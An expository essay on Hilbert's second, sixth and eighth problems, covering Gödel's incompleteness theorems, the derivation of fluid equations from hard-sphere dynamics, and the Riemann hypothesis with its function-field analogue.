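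If *T* proved *G*, some number would code the proof. A calculation in *T* would confirm this and so prove the negation of *G*, making *T* inconsistent. A consistent *T* therefore does not prove *G*, so *G* is true. To show that *T* does not prove the negation of *G* either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

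For the second theorem, let Con(*T*) be the sentence that no number *x* codes a proof of 0 = 1:

Con(*T*): for every *x*, not Proof(*x*, code of 0 = 1).

The argument that a consistent *T* does not prove *G* is elementary reasoning about finite strings, so one can repeat it inside *T*. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists the three facts about provability that this usually requires:

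1. If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves that *A* is provable.
2. *T* proves that if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" are provable, so is *B*.
3. *T* proves that if *A* is provable, then it is provable that *A* is provable.

Now reason inside *T* and suppose that *G* is provable. By the third fact, the statement "*G* is provable" is itself provable. That statement is equivalent to the negation of *G*, so both *G* and its negation are provable, and hence so is 0 = 1. *T* therefore proves that Con(*T*) implies *G*. If *T* also proved Con(*T*), it would prove *G*, which is impossible.

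The second theorem rules out proving Con(*T*) from the axioms of *T*, or from any weaker axioms, but it does not rule out a proof from other axioms. For example, one can easily prove in set theory that PA is consistent, by defining the set of whole numbers and showing that PA's axioms are true of them. But this proof uses axioms stronger than PA's, and Hilbert needed to justify strong theories with weak ones. If PA contains all finitary methods, then no finitary method can prove Con(PA), let alone the consistency of analysis.

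### Whether the theorems end the programme

The Simons Foundation labels the second problem "It's complicated" partly because people still disagree about whether Gödel's result resolves it. They disagree partly because Hilbert never defined "finitary". Gödel wrote in 1931 that there might be finitary methods outside the systems he had studied, and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, agreed. Since about 1934, however, nearly everyone has accepted that PA contains every method Hilbert's school had used as finitary. William Tait later argued that finitary reasoning is exactly what one can do in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a much weaker system that has no "for all" or "there is". Georg Kreisel's broader analysis extends finitary reasoning as far as PA, which still cannot prove Con(PA).

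Craig Smorynski argued in 1977 that the first theorem already defeats the programme. A sentence like *G* is a general statement about numbers, of a kind Hilbert considered finitary. Stronger, infinite mathematics can prove it but the finitary theory it concerns cannot, so infinite methods establish some finitary results that finitary methods can't reach. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert only needed infinite mathematics never to contradict finitary mathematics. This reply seems fair, but even the weaker aim needs a finitary proof of consistency.

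Detlefsen also questioned whether Con(*T*) is the only formula that expresses consistency. The second theorem depends on the three facts about provability, and he argued that a formula can express provability without satisfying all of them. Some such formulas give consistency statements that *T* can prove. Grobner's simplest example counts a statement as provable if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1, which makes consistency trivial. Rosser's subtler version counts a proof of *A* only if no earlier proof establishes the negation of *A*. But Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that many inconsistent theories are consistent in Rosser's sense, so proving consistency in his sense doesn't rule out the contradictions that worried Hilbert.

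Kripke (2021), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, instead considers Hilbert's own method of replacing ε-terms by numbers. He shows that a system that could prove this method always works would have to prove a statement that falls within its own scope, which leads to a contradiction. The method would thus have failed as a proof within the system even if nobody had thought of Con(*T*).

Sergei Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) keeps the usual notion of provability but changes the form of the consistency statement. Artemov notes that Hilbert's claim concerns any particular derivation one is given, whereas Con(PA) begins with "for every *x*". The axioms of PA hold for the whole numbers, but also in non-standard models, which contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". Con(PA) is false in some of these models because one of the extra elements behaves like the code of a proof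 of 0 = 1. No real derivation has such a code, so Artemov considers Con(PA) too strong. He replaces it with an infinite series of statements, one for each whole number *n*, that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov proves this series with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of an algorithm that produces a PA proof of each statement, and a single PA proof that the algorithm always succeeds. No formula of arithmetic can define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but for any limit on complexity, some formula defines it up to that limit. Given a derivation, the algorithm finds a limit that covers all its formulas. It then builds a PA proof that the axioms used are true in this restricted sense and that the rules preserve this truth, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1, which is not true.

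Responding to an earlier version, Heck objected that "PA proves, for each *n*, that *n* is not a proof of 0 = 1" is a very weak claim. A theory much weaker than PA proves the same about every theory that contains a little arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If *n* is not a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation shows this. If it is, the theory being described is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement that *n* is not such a proof. Artemov accepts that selectors can use this trick, and excludes such selectors by requiring that the algorithm come from a genuine informal argument. But then the assurance comes from the informal argument, and whoever relies on it must already trust PA's induction axioms. The difference between proving that a statement is provable and proving the statement also matters in AI alignment, for agents that reason about their own proofs.

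Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, rejects the argument from non-standard models because it would apply to almost any statement about all numbers. His example is the statement that 42 is not a sum of three cubes, which was undecided until Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three such cubes later that year. For all anyone knew when Chow wrote, the equation might have had solutions only among non-standard numbers, but nobody would have concluded from this that the usual formula was a bad translation of the question.

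Grobner extends Artemov's construction to set theory and gives it a more modest role. In his account, a selector proof is stronger than separate proofs of all the individual statements but weaker than a proof of Con(*T*), and Gödel excluded only the last. This refines our understanding of what the second theorem forbids, but it does little for the programme, because Artemov also reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that contains both PA and Con(PA). Set theory is such a theory, so PA cannot prove its consistency this way. A selector proof within set theory exists, but it relies on the infinite methods that Hilbert wanted to secure.

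### What logicians salvaged

Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 by adding one principle about ordinals to finitary reasoning. Ordinals continue the ordering of the whole numbers with ω, the first ordinal after all of them, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all further towers of this kind. Every ordinal below ε₀ can be written as a finite expression, such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 5, and any two of these expressions can be compared mechanically.

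Gentzen's principle implies that every descending sequence of these ordinals ends. For instance, a sequence starting at ω² can drop to ω·1000 + 7 and, eight steps later, be at ω·999 plus a billion, but the multiple of ω can fall only a thousand times, so the sequence must end. In outline, Gentzen gave every derivation an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce an endless descent, so no derivation of a contradiction exists.

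PA can prove the same principle for each ordinal below ε₀, but by the second theorem it cannot prove it for ε₀ itself. Gentzen thought his principle "indisputable", though it goes beyond what most people mean by finitary. The same kind of induction can show that Hilbert's corrections to ε-terms eventually stop, which is why Zach writes that the infinite returns "through a back door". Gentzen's approach also gave logicians a way to measure a theory by the ordinal needed to prove its consistency.

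Stephen Simpson asked how much of mathematics Hilbert's original programme could still cover. He and Harvey Friedman developed reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a given theorem needs. The main axiom of WKL₀, an important system in this field, states that a tree with infinitely many nodes and at most two branches at each contains an infinite path. WKL₀ proves many theorems of analysis, including the Hahn–Banach theorem and the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Yet if it proves that for every number *x* there is a number *y* with a property that one can check by calculation, then PRA proves this too. If Tait is right that PRA captures finitary reasoning, this result achieves Hilbert's aim for the part of analysis that WKL₀ covers.

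WKL₀ cannot prove that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. That theorem needs a stronger system, one that proves the same statements about whole numbers as PA. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that one can develop most of classical analysis in theories that prove nothing about whole numbers that PA cannot. These theories are consistent if PA is, so Gentzen's induction up to ε₀ is enough to prove their consistency too.

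Ulrich Kohlenbach uses related techniques to extract numerical information from proofs, a practice known as proof mining. A simple example is the theorem that every increasing sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 converges. There is no general bound on when such a sequence settles down, because it might stay at 0 for a billion terms and then rise. But suppose we choose a rule *g* and only want a position *n* from which the sequence rises by at most 1/10 over the next *g*(*n*) terms. We can lay ten stretches end to end from position 0, using *g* to set the length of each from its starting position. If the sequence rose by more than 1/10 on every stretch, it would rise by more than 1 altogether, which is impossible. At least one stretch must therefore work, which gives a bound on *n* that depends on *g* but not on the sequence.

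Kohlenbach proved general theorems that guarantee bounds of this kind for large classes of proofs, partly by extending a method Gödel published in 1958. In 2009 he and Laurențiu Leuștean obtained such a bound from a proof of the mean ergodic theorem, which concerns long-run averages.

Proof assistants such as Lean carry out the first step of Hilbert's plan with a formal language and a small program that checks every step of a proof. Many of these languages descend from the theory of types, which Russell developed to avoid his paradox. Writing proofs in them can be slow. Thomas Hales solved the sphere-packing part of Hilbert's eighteenth problem in 1998, and the full formal verification took another two decades, according to the Simons Foundation. The second step, a proof of consistency, is still missing in the form Hilbert wanted. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that the system behind Lean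 is consistent if set theory remains consistent when one adds axioms for certain very large infinite sets. A Lean check like the one for the Riemann hypothesis therefore confirms that a proof follows the rules, but the consistency of those rules rests on an assumption about infinite sets.

### The continuum hypothesis

Hilbert's first problem also ended with a result about what axioms cannot prove. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set has a size between the two. By 1940 Gödel had shown that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute it, by considering only sets that can be built up in stages from definitions. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either, by adding new real numbers to a model of set theory. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. Almost everyone believes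 that Con(PA) is true, and standard set theory proves it, but mathematicians do not agree on which new axioms should decide the continuum hypothesis. Gödel thought it false and hoped for axioms that would refute it. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that one well-known candidate axiom implies another. Both axioms imply that exactly one infinite size lies between the whole numbers and the real numbers. The Simons Foundation announced that the two would present their continuation of this search at the 2026 congress in Philadelphia.

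### The value of an exact goal

Hilbert's second problem, posed in 1900, was probably too loosely stated to refute, because he specified neither a formal system nor the methods that a consistency proof could use. By 1930 Gödel could name a specific system, *Principia Mathematica*, in the title of his paper and prove something about every possible derivation in it. By his own later account, he was working on Hilbert's programme, trying to prove the consistency of analysis, when he discovered the first incompleteness theorem, which became an obstacle to it. The decision problem, which led Church and Turing to define computation, came from the same effort to treat proofs as exact objects.

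Exactness also made it possible to catch a false claim of success. Hilbert had told the Bologna congress that the consistency of number theory was established, and that claim might have stood if the goal had been vaguer. Because Ackermann had written down a definite procedure, von Neumann could produce a counterexample to it soon after Gödel's announcement. Hilbert left the notion of a finitary method undefined, however, and philosophers still disagree about it. So an unreachable goal can be productive if it is exact enough to be shown unreachable, although the people who showed this also had a formal language and a decade of failed proofs to work with.

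## The sixth problem and the partial axiomatisation of physics

Hilbert's sixth problem asked for axioms of physics. It never became as exact as the second problem eventually did, but mathematicians have drawn several exact questions from it and answered some of them. Besides axioms for probability and mechanics, Hilbert wanted a rigorous version of the limiting processes in Ludwig Boltzmann's work "which lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", which are fluids or solids treated as continuous matter, ignoring their atoms.

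### Axioms for probability and quantum theory

Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. He represented every event as a set of possible outcomes, so that "the die shows an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}, and required three things of a probability *P*:

1. *P*(*A*) is at least 0 for every event *A*.
2. The event that contains all outcomes has probability 1.
3. If no two of the events *A*₁, *A*₂, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is *P*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) + …, even if the list is infinite.

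The third axiom covers, for example, tossing a fair coin until it comes up heads. The chance that heads eventually comes up is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Length and area obey the same rule of addition, so Kolmogorov could use the existing theory of measure. He called two events independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. This definition is also central to deriving the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms.

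Mathematicians generally regard the probability part of the sixth problem as settled. People still disagree about whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, but one can prove theorems from the axioms without taking a side.

In 1932 John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's consistency programme, published axioms for quantum mechanics, a theory that did not exist in 1900. Physicists had found two versions in the 1920s, one using infinite matrices and one using waves. Von Neumann described both using a single space of vectors, known as a Hilbert space. The state of a system is a vector of length 1, and in the simplest case each possible result of a measurement corresponds to a direction at right angles to the others. The probability of a result is the square of the state's component in that direction. If the components are 3/5 and 4/5, for example, the probabilities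 are 9/25 and 16/25. Von Neumann gave one rule for how the state changes between measurements and another for how it changes during one, and physicists still disagree about what counts as a measurement.

Quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, has axioms but too few examples known to satisfy them. Arthur Wightman proposed a set of axioms in the 1950s, and Rudolf Haag and Daniel Kastler proposed another in 1964. One requirement is that measurements in two places cannot affect each other if light could not travel from one to the other in time. Fields whose particles never interact satisfy the axioms. By the mid-1970s, James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others had also constructed interacting fields in two and three dimensions, including time. As of mid-2026, there was no accepted interacting example in four dimensions, the number in the real world, and solving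 the Clay Institute's Yang–Mills problem would require constructing one. Physicists make very accurate predictions with interacting four-dimensional theories, but nobody has proved that these theories satisfy the axioms.

### Three descriptions of a gas

The passage from atoms to fluids took much longer than the axioms of probability. The usual approach describes a gas at three levels. At the lowest level it consists of *N* identical hard spheres of diameter *ε*, which obey Newton's laws. They move in straight lines until they touch, and then bounce. If *ω* is the direction of the line joining their centres, a collision changes the velocities *v* and *w* to

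*v*′ = *v* − ((*v* − *w*)·*ω*)*ω* and *w*′ = *w* + ((*v* − *w*)·*ω*)*ω*.

In other words, the spheres swap the parts of their velocities that lie along this line.

At the middle level, one no longer follows individual spheres. Boltzmann used a function *f*(*t*, *x*, *v*), the density of particles that are at position *x* and have velocity *v* at time *t*. His equation of 1872 has the form

∂*f*/∂*t* + *v*·∇*f* = *α* × (gain − loss).

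The left side describes particles that move without colliding. The gain term counts collisions that give a particle the velocity *v*, the loss term counts collisions that change a particle's velocity from *v* to another value, and *α* is the collision rate. At the highest level, the fluid equations involve only the density, average velocity and temperature at each point. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity.

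Mathematicians made progress on the step from Boltzmann's equation to the fluid equations first. If collisions are very frequent, the velocities near each point soon follow a bell curve completely determined by the density, average velocity and temperature there. Boltzmann's equation then yields equations for these three quantities. Hilbert worked on this step himself.

The step from Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation was harder, and it was not even a clear mathematical question until Harold Grad specified the right limit about half a century after Hilbert's lecture. Suppose the spheres are in a box of volume 1. In one unit of time, a sphere sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of about *ε*², so it hits about *Nε*² others. Grad therefore let *N* grow and *ε* shrink while keeping

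*Nε*² = *α*

fixed. This is the Boltzmann–Grad limit. If *α* = 1, for example, one can have a million spheres of diameter 1/1,000 or a trillion of diameter 1/1,000,000. Each sphere collides about once per unit of time in both cases. But the spheres fill a share of the box of roughly *Nε*³ = *αε*, which is a thousandth in the first case and a millionth in the second, so the gas becomes more and more dilute.

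In this limit, the precise task is to prove that the density of the spheres approaches the solution of Boltzmann's equation as *ε* goes to 0.

### Collisions that depend on earlier collisions

To count collisions between particles with velocities *v* and *w*, Boltzmann multiplied their densities, *f*(*v*)*f*(*w*). This is correct if the two particles are independent in Kolmogorov's sense. If they have collided before, directly or through a chain of other particles, their positions and velocities are related and the product may be wrong. The exact equation for one particle involves the joint density of two, the equation for two involves the joint density of three, and so on. If the particles are independent, one can stop after the first equation.

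A recollision, in which two particles meet again after separating, is unlikely because they have to hit a target of width *ε*. But the number of possible collision histories grows quickly with time, so the probabilities of the unlikely ones might add up.

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation is correct for a short time if the particles start out almost independent. He wrote the density at a given time as a sum over the collision histories that could lead to it. He showed that histories with recollisions contribute nothing in the limit, and that the remaining terms match those in a similar expansion of the solution of Boltzmann's equation.

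Lanford could prove that his sum converges, but only for a fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a particle's collisions. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods, with some exaggeration, to solving *f*′ = *f*², whose solution becomes infinite after a finite time. The methods ignore the cancellation between gain and loss terms. A series can also stop converging while the solution still exists. For example, the equation *y*′ = −*y*² with *y*(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 + *t*), which exists for all later times, but the series 1 − *t* + *t*² − … converges only while *t* is less than 1.

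Lanford's result covers only a fraction of the mean free time, during which most particles don't collide even once. That is too short to derive the fluid equations, which requires more and more collisions per particle. For almost fifty years, later results were limited to short times, very thin gases or small departures from equilibrium.

### How Deng, Hani and Ma extended the proof

In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed Lanford's time limit for spheres in unbounded space, proving that the spheres follow Boltzmann's equation for as long as it has a smooth solution. They divided the time into layers short enough for a series like Lanford's to converge in each. But the particles are independent only at the start of the first layer. Earlier estimates also required near-independence at every position and velocity at the start but gave it only on average at the end, so one could not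 simply apply them again in the next layer.

The three therefore keep an explicit record of the correlations. For two particles, they write the joint density as

*f*₂(1, 2) = *f*(1)*f*(2) + *E*(1, 2),

where *E* is the departure from independence, and they use similar corrections for larger groups. At the end of each layer they compare the independent part with the solution of Boltzmann's equation, and they do not trace it back any further. They trace only the corrections back through earlier layers, which keeps the series under control.

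Each correction is a sum over histories that could have linked the particles. The proof represents each history as a diagram called a molecule, with a dot for each collision and a line for each particle's path between collisions. A recollision creates a closed loop. Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves* that each extra loop multiplies the number of possible diagrams by a power of |log *ε*|, but also multiplies the probability of each diagram by a positive power of *ε*. As *ε* goes to 0, the fall in probability outweighs the growth in number.

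The hardest part is proving that the loops make a history this much less likely. The probability is an integral over many positions and velocities, and the quality of the estimate depends on the order of integration. The proof uses an algorithm that cuts each diagram into pieces with one or two collisions. A piece that contains a recollision contributes a small factor, but other pieces can make the estimate worse, so the algorithm has to produce enough of the useful ones. Bodineau and colleagues give the example of a ladder-shaped diagram across two layers. Removing the dots in the right order gives a small factor for every rung, while a different order could give just one for the whole ladder.

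In unbounded space, the proof could rely on a theorem that a fixed number of spheres can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart. The theorem does not hold in a box, where two spheres can collide repeatedly. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) introduced a new cutting algorithm for a box in which a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. Deng, Hani and Ma combined their result with earlier theorems about Boltzmann's equation to derive the compressible Euler equations and, for small disturbances of a gas in equilibrium, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations with heat flow.

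Much of the method came from Deng and Hani's earlier work on waves. They had derived an equation similar to Boltzmann's for large numbers of interacting waves, and had introduced the time layers and the use of correlations to extend the derivation to long times. Kenig thinks it fair to say that the work on particles was possible only because of that earlier work.

The theorems for the box assume that the particles start out almost independent and that Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution throughout. They also assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution, which excludes shock waves. They don't address whether Navier–Stokes flows can become singular. If *α* grows while *ε* shrinks, the product of *α*, the elapsed time and a bound on the solution must stay well below the square root of log|log *ε*|. For this square root to reach even 10, *ε* would have to be a decimal with more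 than 10⁴³ zeros after the point. One can instead let *ε* go to 0 first and then increase *α*, but either way the result concerns a limit and can't be used to estimate how accurate the fluid equations are for a real gas.

### Objections

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts that the derivation is mathematically rigorous but argues that the sixth problem is still open. His first objection, which is correct, is that the spheres fill a vanishing share of space, so the result covers a dilute gas and not a dense fluid such as a liquid. Bodineau and colleagues write that deriving the fluid equations directly, without assuming low density, "is far from being understood", and that complete results exist only for particles whose motion includes some randomness. But Hilbert did refer to Boltzmann's work, and Deng and colleagues claim in their abstract to resolve the sixth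 problem only "as it pertains to" deriving the fluid equations by way of Boltzmann's theory.

Gao also objects that independence breaks down in a dense fluid, so Boltzmann's equation cannot be a step towards the fluid equations. This objection is less convincing, because the proof never applies Boltzmann's equation to a dense fluid. The collision rate *α* grows more slowly than 1/*ε*, so *αε* goes to 0, and with it the share of space the spheres fill.

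Hard spheres are also an idealisation, since real molecules attract and repel one another at a distance. Bodineau and colleagues describe the case of forces with unlimited range as "fully open", apart from some early partial results. The main difficulty is that the gain and loss terms in Boltzmann's equation do not converge separately, so only their difference is well defined.

A much older objection concerns the direction of time. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt pointed out that reversing the velocities of all the particles in a gas would, under Newton's laws, take it back through its earlier states. But under Boltzmann's equation entropy never decreases, so it seems impossible to derive the equation from Newton's laws. Lanford had already shown that there is no contradiction. His theorem and the later ones assume that the particles start out almost independent. As a gas evolves, collisions leave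 faint correlations between its particles. Reversing the velocities turns these into correlations between particles that are about to collide, so the reversed state does not meet the assumption.

Deng and colleagues suggest that one could view their theorem as justifying how Boltzmann's irreversible theory emerges from Newton's reversible one, at least near equilibrium. This seems fair, but the theorem leaves open why real gases start out in states with so little correlation.

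### Who decides whether the problem is solved

The Clay Institute has rules for deciding whether one of its prize problems has been solved. Hilbert's problems have no such procedure, and accounts of the same work differ. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* refers to Deng's "eventual resolution to Hilbert's sixth problem". Live Science's *Mathematicians just solved a 125-year-old problem, uniting 3 theories in physics* is more cautious in its text than in its headline, saying that the three mathematicians "may have just done it".

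The institutions that gave Deng prizes made narrower claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its citation for a research award to Deng and Hani, calls the problem of deriving large-scale laws from microscopic models "essentially unsolved" and credits them and Ma with having "solved part of the problem". The citation for Deng's Fields Medal in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions the derivation of Boltzmann's equation "for rarefied gases" but does not mention Hilbert.

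These accounts differ mainly over what counts as the sixth problem. Kenig notes that mathematicians now often use the name informally for only the passage from atoms to continua. This invites problem substitution, because a reader who hears that the sixth problem is solved may think that physics as a whole now has axioms. The Simons Foundation labels the problem "Resolved for some cases", which fits Hilbert's wording best, and expects the search for solid foundations of physics to be "a never-ending quest". Specialists can agree on what Deng, Hani and Ma proved because Grad had turned one part of Hilbert's request into an exact question, but nobody has found an equally exact question for the axiomatisation of physics in general.

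## The Riemann hypothesis and its solved analogue over function fields

The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known part of Hilbert's eighth problem. It concerns the zeros of a zeta function, which is built from the primes. Bernhard Riemann had stated it exactly in 1859, so nobody had to extract a precise question from it, as Grad did with part of the sixth problem. In the 1920s mathematicians began studying a toy problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. They solved it in the 1940s, but the original stayed open until November 2026.

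### What the hypothesis implies about primes

When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, Riemann's zeta function is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = the product of 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ) over all primes *p*.

The sum and the product agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers except *s* = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line in the complex plane.

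To see the connection with primes, give every power of a prime *p* the weight log *p*, and give all other numbers the weight 0. Let ψ(*x*) be the total weight of the numbers up to *x*. For example, ψ(10) = log 2520, or about 7.8. Then

ψ(*x*) = *x* − (the sum of *x*^ρ/ρ over the zeros ρ) − smaller terms,

where the sum leaves out the zeros at −2, −4 and so on. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like *x*^β. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would come with another whose real part is 0.6, and the error would sometimes reach roughly *x*^0.6. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than √*x*, which is as small as it can be.

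Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, which include about 37.6 billion primes. A standard formula misses the exact count by only 38,262. Counting can't guarantee a limit on the error for all larger numbers, but the hypothesis would. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error in the number of primes up to *x* is at most √*x* log *x*/(8π) for every *x* from 2,657 onwards. For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

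Before 2026, the evidence for the hypothesis was strong but incomplete. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that the first several trillion all do, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Neither result excludes a zero off the line higher up.

### Polynomials instead of whole numbers

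A finite field is a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The field of 5 elements consists of the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. Polynomials with coefficients in a finite field behave much like whole numbers. One can divide them with remainder, and each factors uniquely into irreducible polynomials, which take the place of primes.

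Suppose the field has *q* elements, and consider only polynomials with leading coefficient 1. There are *q*ⁿ of degree *n*, and each counts as having size *q*ⁿ. Replacing whole numbers by these sizes in Riemann's sum gives

1 + *q*·*q*⁻ˢ + *q*²·*q*⁻²ˢ + … = 1/(1 − *q*¹⁻ˢ),

which has no zeros at all. The counterpart of ψ(*x*) is also free of error. If every power of an irreducible polynomial of degree *d* has weight *d*, then the total weight in degree *n* is exactly *q*ⁿ. For *q* = 5 and *n* = 2, the 5 squares of linear polynomials have weight 1 each and the 10 irreducible quadratics have weight 2 each, which makes 25.

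Errors appear when one enlarges the number system. One can add √2 to the rational numbers, and in the same way one can add a square root *y* of *x*³ + *x* to the fractions formed from polynomials in *x*. The result is a function field, a number system made of functions on a curve, in this case the curve *y*² = *x*³ + *x*. If we write *T* for *q*⁻ˢ, the zeta function of a curve is a ratio of two polynomials:

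*Z*(*T*) = (1 − α₁*T*)(1 − α₂*T*)…(1 − α₂*g**T*) / ((1 − *T*)(1 − *qT*)).

The numerator has 2*g* factors, where *g* is the genus, a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is (0 for a line, 1 for an elliptic curve). The zeta function is zero when *q*ˢ equals one of the numbers α. Such an *s* has real part 1/2 exactly when |α| = √*q*, so the Riemann hypothesis for the curve is the claim that every α has absolute value √*q*.

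This is equivalent to a claim about counting points. Let *N*ₙ be the number of points on the curve with coordinates in the field of *q*ⁿ elements, including any points at infinity. Then

*N*ₙ = *q*ⁿ + 1 − (the sum of the *n*th powers of the numbers α).

The formula resembles the one for ψ(*x*), but it involves only 2*g* numbers instead of infinitely many zeros. If each α has absolute value √*q*, the number of points over the original field differs from *q* + 1 by at most 2*g*√*q*. Conversely, if the corresponding bound holds over all the larger fields, no α can have absolute value greater than √*q*, because its powers would outgrow the bound. None can have a smaller absolute value either, because the αs come in pairs whose product is *q*.

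For *y*² = *x*³ + *x* over the field of 5 elements, putting in *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 gives *x*³ + *x* = 0, 2, 0, 0, 3. The squares in this field are 0, 1 and 4, so only *x* = 0, 2 and 3 give a point, each with *y* = 0. With the point at infinity, the curve has 4 points. This differs from *q* + 1 = 6 by 2, which is within the bound of 2√5, or about 4.47. The numbers α are 1 + 2*i* and 1 − 2*i*, both of absolute value √5. Their squares add up to −6, so the formula gives 25 + 1 + 6 = 32 points over the field of 25 elements.

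### From Artin to Deligne

In his 1921 thesis, Emil Artin introduced these zeta functions for curves of the form *y*² = *f*(*x*) and checked the hypothesis in examples. Helmut Hasse proved it for elliptic curves in the 1930s. His proof can be stated using the Frobenius map *F*, which raises each coordinate of a point to the power *q*. The field of *q* elements consists of exactly the solutions of *x*^*q* = *x*, so the points to be counted are those that *F* fixes.

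Points on an elliptic curve can be added, so for whole numbers *m* and *n* one can form the map that sends *P* to *mP* − *nF*(*P*). Its degree, roughly the number of points that it sends to any one point, is

*m*² − *amn* + *qn*²,

where *a* is *q* + 1 minus the number of points. A degree can't be negative. This quadratic expression is never negative only if *a*² ≤ 4*q*, which is the required bound.

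André Weil announced a proof for all curves in 1940 and published it in full in 1948, after rewriting the foundations of algebraic geometry to support it. He used the surface whose points are pairs (*P*, *Q*) of points on the curve. The pairs with *Q* = *P* form one curve on this surface, and the pairs with *Q* = *F*(*P*) form another. The two curves cross exactly at the points to be counted, and a general inequality about crossing curves limits their number.

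In 1949 Weil conjectured similar results for equations in any number of variables. He suggested that the counts could be explained by a finite-field version of a formula from topology, which gives the number of points that a map leaves in place. Bernard Dwork proved in 1960, by a different method, that the zeta functions are ratios of polynomials. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators then developed étale cohomology, which supplied the formula Weil had suggested but did not by itself give the absolute values of the zeros. Grothendieck hoped to obtain them from more general conjectures that he could not prove. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 without those conjectures, using an idea from Robert Rankin's work on modular forms.

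This work led to results well beyond point counts. Deligne's theorem implied Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1916 conjecture about the size of the coefficients in the expansion of *x*(1 − *x*)²⁴(1 − *x*²)²⁴(1 − *x*³)²⁴…, an infinite product with no obvious connection to finite fields. In 2013 Yitang Zhang used estimates that depend on Deligne's work to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The analogue was a stepping stone to results about ordinary primes, although it has not led to a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis.

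### Stepanov's method

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for curves *y*² = *f*(*x*), and Enrico Bombieri extended the method to all curves a few years later. The main task is to count the elements *x* for which *f*(*x*) is a nonzero square. If *q* is odd, these are the solutions of

*f*(*x*)^((*q* − 1)/2) = 1.

A polynomial has at most as many roots as its degree. If *f* is a cubic, this equation has degree 3(*q* − 1)/2, which is more than the number of elements in the field when *q* is above 3, so the bound is useless.

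Stepanov improved it with multiplicity. He constructed an auxiliary polynomial *R* that vanishes to a high order ℓ at each of these elements, meaning that *R* is divisible by (*x* − *b*)^ℓ for each such element *b*. Each element then uses up ℓ of the degree, so their number is at most the degree divided by ℓ. One can keep the degree of *R* below about

ℓ*q*/2 + *C*(*q* + ℓ²),

where *C* depends only on the degree of *f*. Dividing by ℓ gives at most *q*/2 + *C*(*q*/ℓ + ℓ) elements. If ℓ is close to √*q*, this is about *q*/2 + 2*C*√*q*. The same argument limits the number of *x* for which *f*(*x*) is not a square, which gives a lower bound on the number of squares. The constant is larger than it should be, but a bound of this form over all larger fields is enough to force |α| = √*q*.

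To make *R* vanish to such a high order without giving it an even higher degree, Stepanov wrote it as a sum with unknown coefficients and factors such as *x*^*q*. For *R* to vanish to order ℓ, *R* and its first ℓ − 1 derivatives must be zero. The derivative of *x*^*q* is *qx*^(*q* − 1), which is zero because *q* = 0 in this field, so *x*^*q* behaves like a constant under differentiation. At the elements of the field, *x*^*q* also equals *x*. This leaves fewer conditions than unknown coefficients, so there is a solution in which not all the coefficients are zero. Stepanov also had to show that the terms of *R* do not cancel.

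### What the whole numbers lack

The proofs for curves rely on features that whole numbers do not have. One is the Frobenius map, which works in a field of *q* elements because (*a* + *b*)^*q* = *a*^*q* + *b*^*q* there. The same equation fails for whole numbers. For example, (1 + 1)³ is 8, but 1³ + 1³ is 2.

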